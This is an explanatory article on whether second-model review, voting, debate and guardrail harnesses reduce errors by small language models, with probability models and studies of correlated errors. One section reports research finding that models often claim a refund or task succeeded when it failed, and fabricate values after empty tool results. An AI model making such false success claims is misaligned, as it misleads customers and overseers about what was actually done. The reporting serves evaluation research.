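# Multi-Model Review and Guardrail Harnesses for Small Language Models: Evidence on Whether They Reduce Errors

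## How outputs are checked and how success is measured

A language model answers a prompt by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This process doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or that it has the format the surrounding software needs. Developers commonly address this by having a second model check the answer for mistakes, or by wrapping the model in a guardrail harness, which is ordinary software that tests each step and requests another attempt when a test fails. Both remedies appeal most to people who run small models, which make more mistakes but cost little to call again.

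### Small models and why people run them

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A small language model has roughly one billion to a few tens of billions of parameters and can usually run on a single consumer or workstation graphics card, but there is no agreed cutoff. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025, that included most models under 10 billion parameters. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, set the cutoff at 7 billion, while Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SLM-MUX*, use "billions to tens of billions". A finding about "small models" can therefore concern a 1.5-billion-parameter model or one twenty times larger, and the difference in size often matters.

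The main attraction of small models is cost. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, according to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. The next is privacy, since data that stays on a local machine never reaches an outside company. On quality, the research group Epoch AI found in data running to August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, it added, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

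*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) gives a less encouraging account from practice. Hegghammer, an academic who works with sensitive extremist material, spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards and now runs a 27-billion-parameter model on them. The model can probably do 70 per cent of the jobs Hegghammer gives to AI agents, but Hegghammer doesn't know beforehand whether a given job falls in the other 30 per cent. Companies also now rent out much larger open models at a tenth to a twentieth of the flagship price, which weakens the cost argument for local hardware but not the privacy argument.

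### A refund in three tool calls

Suppose a shop uses a small model to handle returns. A customer has ordered a kettle for $40 and a clock for $25, and writes in to say that the clock arrived broken. The model must look up the customer, read the order and refund $25. It can do none of this by itself. At each step it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, and the shop's software runs the function and adds the result to the model's prompt. The last call should look like this:

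`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "amount": 25.00}}`

After that the model tells the customer what it has done. Researchers use very similar tasks. *LifeMem* (2026) includes a transcript of a task from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which a model finds a user by name and postcode, fetches the order and returns two items. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has a stricter version, in which the customer must supply a PIN and the order must pass an eligibility check before the return goes through.

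In a multi-step task, each step builds on the one before, so even small error rates compound. Zambelli (2026) calculates in *Forge*, a paper on a guardrail harness, that at 95% accuracy per step, only 77% of five-step tasks finish correctly.

### Three ways the refund can fail

A **malformed call** is one the software cannot run. The model might write "twenty-five" where the function needs a number, call a nonexistent tool such as `refund_customer`, or bury the request in a paragraph of explanation. A validator, which is a check done by ordinary code, can catch all three errors without any information about refunds. Very small models often fail this way. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models under 2 billion parameters and recorded 658 failures. In 89.4% of them, the software could not recover usable JSON, the standard text format for such calls. Only 0.5% were attributed to a wrong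 value, but the scoring recorded just the earliest fault in each call, so some of the unreadable calls may also have contained wrong values.

The model can also write a correctly formatted call with the wrong amount, such as `"amount": 65.00`, which refunds the kettle as well. This call passes a check on format and type because the tool and the order exist and 65 is a number. Such mistakes are the most common kind once models get the syntax right. In *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, inaccurate values were the main argument fault in 223 records, compared with 35 for format and 31 for type.

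Code can catch some wrong values if a developer has written the rule. For example, the tools in *τ-bench* block exchanges of undelivered orders and check that the payment method belongs to the customer. But a rule that caps refunds at the order total would still allow the $65 refund. That amount is wrong because the customer complained only about the clock, which the code can't tell from a message in ordinary English. A reviewer (a model that reads the output and reports errors) could catch the mistake if given the customer's message and the order.

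A model makes a **confident false statement** when, for example, it tells a customer that a refund has gone through and no refund exists. The model may never have called the payment system, or the system may have returned "processing" before the refund failed, as in one task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026). *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed customer-service runs by eight families of large models and found that the models reported success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures.

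Advani tested five models as judges of whether a job had been finished. Even with the whole transcript and the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the job was finished. For a refund, a query to the shop's database settles the question by showing whether the refund was recorded.

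The harness can also make false statements less likely in the first place. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tool results that contained no usable answer. Under a typical business prompt, the main test model never replied dishonestly when the result carried an explicit error status, but it replied dishonestly 45.3% of the time when the status read "ok" and the value was blacked out. In most of those dishonest replies, it presented a value it did not have.

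### Five arrangements for checking

The simplest arrangement is a validator with retry. Code inspects each proposed call before it runs, and if the call fails inspection, the model gets an error message and tries again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a typical version with three verdicts: pass, send corrective feedback, or block. After two unsuccessful retries, the harness blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, sketch another version that hands the job to a large model when the small one keeps failing.

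A developer can instead add one reviewer, which can be the same model as the generator (the model under review) or a different one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) calls the first case fresh-session review, in which the same model reads the output in a new conversation, without the work that led up to it. In cross-model review, a different model reads the output, usually one from another developer. The distinction matters because a fresh session already removes one plausible source of bias, the generator's own earlier reasoning, without requiring a second model. What the reviewer is given to read also matters, because a reviewer that sees only a call for $65 has nothing to compare the amount with.

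In a panel vote, several models each propose a refund amount, and the most common one is used. A developer can also sample several answers from a single model and use the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Voting works well for short answers that software can compare, such as a dollar figure, but poorly for longer text, such as a letter of apology. The vote has to happen before the refund function runs, or the customer will be refunded several times.

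Selection keeps one model's answer instead of taking a vote across models. Wang and colleagues have each small model answer the same question several times, then use the answer from the model that repeated itself most. Ties go to the model with the higher past accuracy. This method can favor a model that is consistently wrong. If one model answers $65 three times and another answers $25 twice and $40 once, the system returns $65 even if that is wrong.

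In debate, the models read one another's answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) uses the usual protocol. Each model first answers alone. In the next round it sees all the other answers and may keep or revise its own. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. A model that answered $65 might correct itself after seeing the clock mentioned in another answer, or the others might switch to $65 after seeing its answer.

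### Detecting an error and correcting it

A model can notice that $65 is wrong without finding the correct answer, $25. It can also be good at correcting errors but bad at detecting them, so measuring one ability provides little evidence about the other.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) let five large models revise their own answers to questions with objectively correct solutions. The models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so a revision was some sign that the original answer was wrong. Accuracy barely changed, because the revisions did not reliably produce the right answer.

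*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found the reverse. The system easily repaired false claims once it had flagged them, but it caught only 19% of the errors about one chemical property, formation energy. A more sensitive detector caught 94–95% of these errors, but accuracy did not improve because the detector didn't supply the correct fact. For the refund, this suggests an error message like "the clock cost $25", which gives the model far more information than "check the amount".

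Some workflows deliberately separate reviewing code from changing it. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of teaching slides on code review, describes a workflow in which the reviewer has read-only access and returns a list of findings. The model that wrote the code must fix each one, investigate it, acknowledge it or dispute it with evidence.

### Catch rate, precision and F1

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 proposed refunds, of which 20 are wrong.

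| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong refund | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct refund | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the reviewer detects: 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 15 of 25, or 60%. The 10 correct refunds that it flagged are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is 10 of 80, or 12.5%. F1 combines catch rate and precision in one number:

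F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

Here that comes to about 67%. When the catch rate and precision differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. A reviewer that flags every refund has a catch rate of 100% and a precision of 20%, so its F1 is 33%.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked models to find missing steps in chains of reasoning. With one prompt, they caught 79% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the catch rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 50%.

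Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same reviewer, with the same 75% catch rate and 12.5% false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 refunds of which 20 are wrong, it still catches 15 but now raises about 122 false alarms. Precision drops from 60% to about 11%. Song planted five errors in every document under review, which is a sensible way to compare reviewers but doesn't reliably show how many of their warnings would be correct in an office where most documents are fine.

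None of these numbers measures whether the customer received the right amount of money. A benchmark has to score the whole task to measure that. *CRM-Agent-Bench* counts a return as successful only if every check declared for the task passes. Those checks can cover the arguments, the order of the steps, the final state of the database and the reply.

### What a fair comparison needs

The proper baseline for a group of models is the best single model in the group. A developer learns very little from finding that three models together outperform the average of the three, because the strongest one alone might do better.

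Three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, and nine answers from almost any source will beat one. A budget-matched control therefore gives the simpler method the same amount of computation. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, Ferreira and colleagues measured 69.9% for one answer from one model and 76.5% for debate, but a vote over nine independent answers scored 76.8%. *PACE* (2026) lists several other recent audits in which the advantage of multi-agent systems shrinks or disappears under matched budgets. But in *MADIAVE* (2025), which extracts unstated product attributes, debate still beat a majority vote when both had ten model calls.

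A matched comparison also needs to specify the unit being matched, such as answers or tokens. Debating models reread each other's answers, so in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens as voting for the same number of answers. For review, the equivalent control is a second review by the same model, so Song compares two fresh-session reviews with one fresh-session review plus one cross-model review.

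### The two claims

The case for multi-model review depends on the claim that a different model catches errors the first one misses. According to the slides from UT Austin, a model checking its own work applies the same blind spot again, while "a different model challenges it". This requires the two models to make different mistakes and the reviewer to be good enough to recognise the generator's. Finding additional errors is not enough to support the claim, because the same model may also find some on a second look.

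Proponents claim that harnesses can make a small model as dependable as a large one. Zambelli reports that an 8-billion-parameter model inside the Forge harness completed 99% of its test workflows, within one percentage point of leading commercial models in the same harness. How well that result generalizes depends on the tasks and on what the scoring counts as completion. A harness that eliminated every malformed call could still let through a well-formed call that is wrong, such as the $65 refund.

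## Probability models of second opinions and retries

Simple probability models predict how much a panel, a reviewer or a retry should improve accuracy. The more optimistic predictions usually assume independence, meaning that a mistake on an item doesn't make another language model, or another attempt, more likely to fail on it. When that assumption is false, most of the predicted benefit can disappear.

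### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest of these models in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Then a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), approaching 100%.

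If three models each judge whether a refund is correct, and each is independently right 80% of the time, then all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such models, the majority is right 98% of the time.

If models that are each right 80% of the time always err together, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time, because the extra votes only repeat the first one. If three independent models are each right only 40% of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

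A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model alone when the models differ in ability. If three independent models have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, their majority is right 86.8% of the time. When the two weaker models agree with each other and disagree with the strongest, the strongest is still more likely to be right, by odds of 9 to about 5.4, but the majority vote overrules it.

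Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that voters are independent just because they don't influence one another. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence. Three models that read the same ambiguous complaint may all refund the wrong item.

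Differences in difficulty between items have the same effect. Suppose 75% of items are easy and 25% are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy items and 35% of the hard ones right. Each model's overall accuracy is then 80%. Even if errors are independent within each group, a majority vote of three models reaches only 81.5%, and a vote of nine reaches 79.3%. Accuracy falls to 75% for a very large panel, which gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong.

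### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this redundancy with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ (phi) is the mean pairwise error correlation. To calculate φ, a researcher marks each model's answer to each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, computes the correlation between the marks for every pair of models, and averages the results. A φ of 0 means the models share no more errors than expected by chance, and a φ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

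The formula comes from how averaging reduces variance. The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the panel carries as much information as a smaller number of independent votes.

| Models in the panel | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 5.0 | 2.0 |

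As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ. At a φ of 0.5, a thousand models provide slightly less information than two independent ones. Kohli's nine large models had a φ of 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same φ could raise that to at most about 2.6.

The formula works best when all pairs of models have similar correlations, and it doesn't directly predict accuracy. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) uses a model in which the agents are all right or all wrong on some fraction of tasks and err independently on the rest. That fraction equals φ. With three voters that are each 80% accurate and a φ of 0.42, the majority is right about 85.6% of the time. The mixture of easy and hard items described above also has a φ of 0.42, but its three-model majority is right only 81.5% of the time, so a developer who knows φ still has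 to test the panel to find its accuracy.

Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When three independent voters, each right 80% of the time, agree, their answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they are instead all right or all wrong together on half of all tasks, and independent on the rest, a unanimous answer is right only 86.3% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can even be evidence that a proposal is bad, if the agents' judgements are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

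### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Its advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

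Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of these programs. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of the two. The programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem even though they had worked separately.

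The result drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process at UCLA had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no published evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

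The critics did not show that better methods would have made the failures independent. But Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless, and it seems to have helped a great deal. In the figures from their reply, an average program failed on about 7 in 10,000 inputs, while an average group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about 1 in a million.

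*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, most of them running large models. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language often didn't help, and many pairs of programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

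Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting therefore protected well against an unusual failure, but much less against a common one.

### Accuracy after a review

A reviewer can help without being a better problem-solver than the generator, provided it notices errors that the generator missed. Suppose reviewer A catches a share cA of the errors and reviewer B catches a share cB. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability (1 − cA)(1 − cB), so their combined catch rate is:

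cA + cB − cA × cB

If reviewer A catches 60% of errors and reviewer B independently catches 50%, together they would catch 80%. If B catches only errors that A also catches, the combined rate stays at 60%. A second reviewer also adds false alarms: two independent reviewers that each wrongly flag 10% of correct answers will together flag 19% of them.

Catching an error is useful only if someone then fixes it, and a false alarm can lead the generator to spoil a correct answer. The following formula includes both effects:

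accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × c × f − a × r × d

- a is the generator's accuracy before the review.
- c is the reviewer's catch rate.
- f is the share of caught errors that the generator fixes.
- r is the reviewer's false-alarm rate.
- d is the chance that a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions with a = 0.8, c = 0.5, f = 0.6, r = 0.2 and d = 0.4. It gets 200 answers wrong. The reviewer catches 100 of these, and the generator fixes 60. The reviewer also flags 160 of the 800 correct answers, and the generator changes 64 of them to wrong answers. Correct answers fall from 800 to 796, so accuracy drops from 80% to 79.6% even though the reviewer caught half of the errors.

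With these rates, review helps any generator whose accuracy is below about 79% and harms any generator above it. Review would raise a generator's accuracy from 50% to 61%, but would lower a 95% accurate generator to about 89%. The same reviewer can therefore improve a weak model's work and damage a strong model's, because the strong model's work contains fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly change.

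*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* derives the same relationship in terms of error rates. In its test on molecular formulas, 22% of the original claims were wrong. The system detected 82% of those errors and repaired 97% of the ones it detected. If false alarms did negligible damage, the formula predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed rate of about 4%.

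The false-alarm rate and the damage rate need separate measurements. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The generator changed only three of them, and all three became wrong. It returned the same answer for the other 15, so they stayed correct. A generator that changed its answers more often when rejected could have lost many more correct answers to the same review.

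*Correction and Corruption* (2026) reduces the problem to two numbers, the share of wrong answers that become right and the share of right answers that become wrong. In the notation used here, these are c × f and r × d. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use equivalent rates to predict what happens when a model revises its answers repeatedly. If the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches this limit:

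correction rate ÷ (correction rate + corruption rate)

For the example above, the limit is 0.30 ÷ 0.38, or about 79%, whatever the starting accuracy. More rounds of the same review would therefore keep lowering the accuracy of a generator that starts above 79%. Yang and colleagues measured both rates in one round and used them to predict five rounds of revision. The predictions closely matched the results for the eight models they tested, five of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. However, they only asked each model the same question again, so they didn't test review by a different model.

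### Reviewing answers that are mostly correct

A reviewer's precision falls when errors are rare, and accuracy can fall with it. Suppose 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. Of the 135 answers it flags, only 40, or about 30%, are wrong.

If the generator fixes 60% of the caught errors and spoils 40% of the flagged correct answers, it gains 24 correct answers and loses 38. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.6%. The reviewer's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the flags to be real.

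A developer can reduce false alarms by using two reviewers and acting only when both flag an answer. If two reviewers with the rates above make independent mistakes, they will both flag 64% of wrong answers but only 1% of correct ones. About 77% of the answers they both flag will actually be wrong. However, this rule catches fewer wrong answers than a single reviewer would, and it reduces false alarms less if the reviewers tend to flag the same correct answers.

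### Compounding errors and retries

Zambelli's figure of 77% for a five-step task is 0.95⁵, which is the success rate if each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. Under the same assumptions, a twenty-step task succeeds 36% of the time.

Retries can reverse much of this loss. Suppose a validator detects every failure, and each attempt has a 95% chance of success regardless of earlier failures. With one retry per step, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the five-step task succeeds 98.8% of the time. With two retries per step, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

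Retries help only with failures that the software can detect. If the validator detects half of them, one retry raises the success rate of a step from 95% to about 97.4%, and the five-step task succeeds 87.5% of the time. Unlimited retries would raise the task's success rate only to 87.8%, because undetected failures, such as the $65 refund, would never trigger a retry.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls errors that a checker cannot detect "blind" errors. At the start of its synthetic study, 10.3% of answers had detectable errors and 33.4% had blind errors, so correcting every detectable error would still have left about a third of the answers wrong.

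For retries to work well, failures must also be unlikely to repeat. A random formatting slip may disappear on the next attempt, but a model that misunderstands a rule may break it every time. If the model always fails on 2% of steps, retries can't raise its reliability above 98% per step, or about 90% over five steps. A specific error message may help in such cases, but this calculation doesn't include that effect.

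### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting to control compounding errors over very long tasks. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per thousand moves would be expected to make more than a thousand errors.

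Each model call in MAKER produces a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system samples answers for each step until one has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, an answer can win by 3 votes to 0 or 4 to 1, but a score of 3 to 1 requires another sample.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for the vote. The correct answer then wins with probability:

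pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99 and k is 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a million steps, which gives only a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Raising k to 4 increases the chance to about 99%. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

The full run used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with k set to 3 and made no errors. OpenAI hasn't disclosed that model's size, so the run isn't direct evidence about models that fit on one graphics card. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, would have been cheaper, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because its online service was more reliable.

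The calculation assumes independent errors, but in the experiment some steps produced wrong answers on both of the first two votes more often than independence would predict. The system reduced these repeated errors by discarding any response that was too long or badly formatted, since both were signs of confused reasoning. Even so, one step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper reproduces for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

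The method also needs a task that splits into tiny steps, with answers that software can check for format and compare exactly. Meyerson and colleagues split the task and supplied the strategy themselves, so the model only had to carry out instructions. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model split multiplication problems into parts itself, and voting raised its success rate on six-digit numbers to 95%.

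Most importantly, voting helps only when the correct answer at each step is more likely than any wrong one. More votes then make the correct answer more likely to win. If a model usually misreads the customer's complaint and proposes a $65 refund, more votes will make the system more likely to choose $65.

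## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

The formulas above show how much depends on error correlation, but not how large that correlation is for real language models. Researchers measure it by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. No model sees another's work, so any overlap must come from the models themselves, the questions or the answer key.

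### Agreement between wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind, with over 350 models. Most of its data are answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

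Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce 12.7% agreement, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

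Some of the overlap occurs because the models are related. Two Llama models from Meta, one with vision and one without, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the Helm questions that both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

A regression estimated each factor's effect. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, the company effect was only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two Helm models from different companies, the regression predicts 60% agreement if both have average accuracy, about 74% if both are one standard deviation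 more accurate than average, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

Shared mistakes also distort automatic grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models got credit for every mistake they shared with it. This inflated their measured accuracy, especially if they came from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

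Kohli measured how this overlap affects a panel of judges. Nine judges from seven model families each labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges decided which of two chatbot replies was better.

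The panel's φ of 0.39, given earlier, comes from MNLI. The other datasets gave similar numbers of effective votes:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

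The panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within the noise, and did worse than the best judge on every other dataset. However, a developer needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best. Extra judges often lowered the panel's accuracy. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have raised accuracy on MNLI.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. If nine judges of the same ability made errors independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would be wrong, compared with 9.1% here. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones, since accuracy was 63.1% on items where at least one judge disagreed.

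Kohli then tried other ways of combining the votes. One standard method infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and another weights the judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any dataset. A method that gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI it did worse than a plain majority vote. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

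### Votes on legal questions and share prices

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a larger panel. Fifteen models answered 305 legal questions with four options each. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

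Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" nearly every answer but that correlated errors stop a vote from finding it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence that the group "knows" the answers, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include a correct one on 98.7% of questions.

Correlated errors only partly explain why the vote lost. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so the weaker ones could outvote the best. The vote still beat eleven of the fifteen models, so it would have helped a developer who didn't know which model to choose.

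The highest correlation was between errors in stock recommendations. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. In 177 cases, all three models recommended buying or selling the same stock and the price about a month later was known. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three together equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 64.9% for three independent voters.

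However, the three models unanimously recommended buying in 97 of 100 cases in calm markets and in 58 of 61 cases after a fall. Identical recommendations must all be right or all be wrong, so this agreement almost guarantees a high correlation. Zhang also excluded recommendations to hold, which removed every case where one model recommended buying and another recommended waiting. The study is good evidence that these models share a preference for buying, but it provides little evidence about whether they would make the same mistakes on a task whose correct answers vary more.

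### Whether a different developer helps

In Kohli's panel, pairs of judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated (φ of about 0.44) than pairs from different companies (0.39). The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

*Beyond Self-Checking* reports a much larger difference. It tested nine leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many disciplines, and found a correlation of 0.77 between models in the same family and 0.54 between models in different families. If these are error correlations like Kohli's, three models from one family would supply about 1.2 effective votes, and three from different families about 1.4.

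The same study shows that combining models can beat the best single one. Its system, Sup, has models check one another's answers and then assembles a solution from the parts that survive. Sup scored 52.15%, 7.41 points above the best single model. Most of that gain came from questions that at least one model had already answered correctly, since Sup solved only three that every model had failed. The result doesn't contradict Kohli's findings about panels, because Sup did much more than count votes.

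*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested 37 models on nine datasets, also supports having a model from a different family check the work. Models gained little from checking their own solutions or those of models in the same family, because they accepted too many wrong ones.

Models can disagree for reasons that have little to do with what they know. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot fabricated citations, models with similar false-alarm rates agreed with one another much more than models with different rates did. Two reviewers can disagree often just because one flags almost everything. Overall agreement can also make models' mistakes look more alike than they are. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models formed a cluster regardless of developer, but they counted shared correct answers as well as shared errors, and accurate models will always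 share many correct answers.

### Separating individual from shared error

A lower correlation is useful only if it makes the models fail together less often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. It depends on three numbers:

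false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is the same as φ for a single pair. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, the average for pairs from the same family in one of the study's tests, both would accept 9.8%. Switching to a different family at the study's average correlation of 0.26 would reduce that to 8.2%. Using models from the same family that each accept only 15% of false claims would reduce it to 6.8%.

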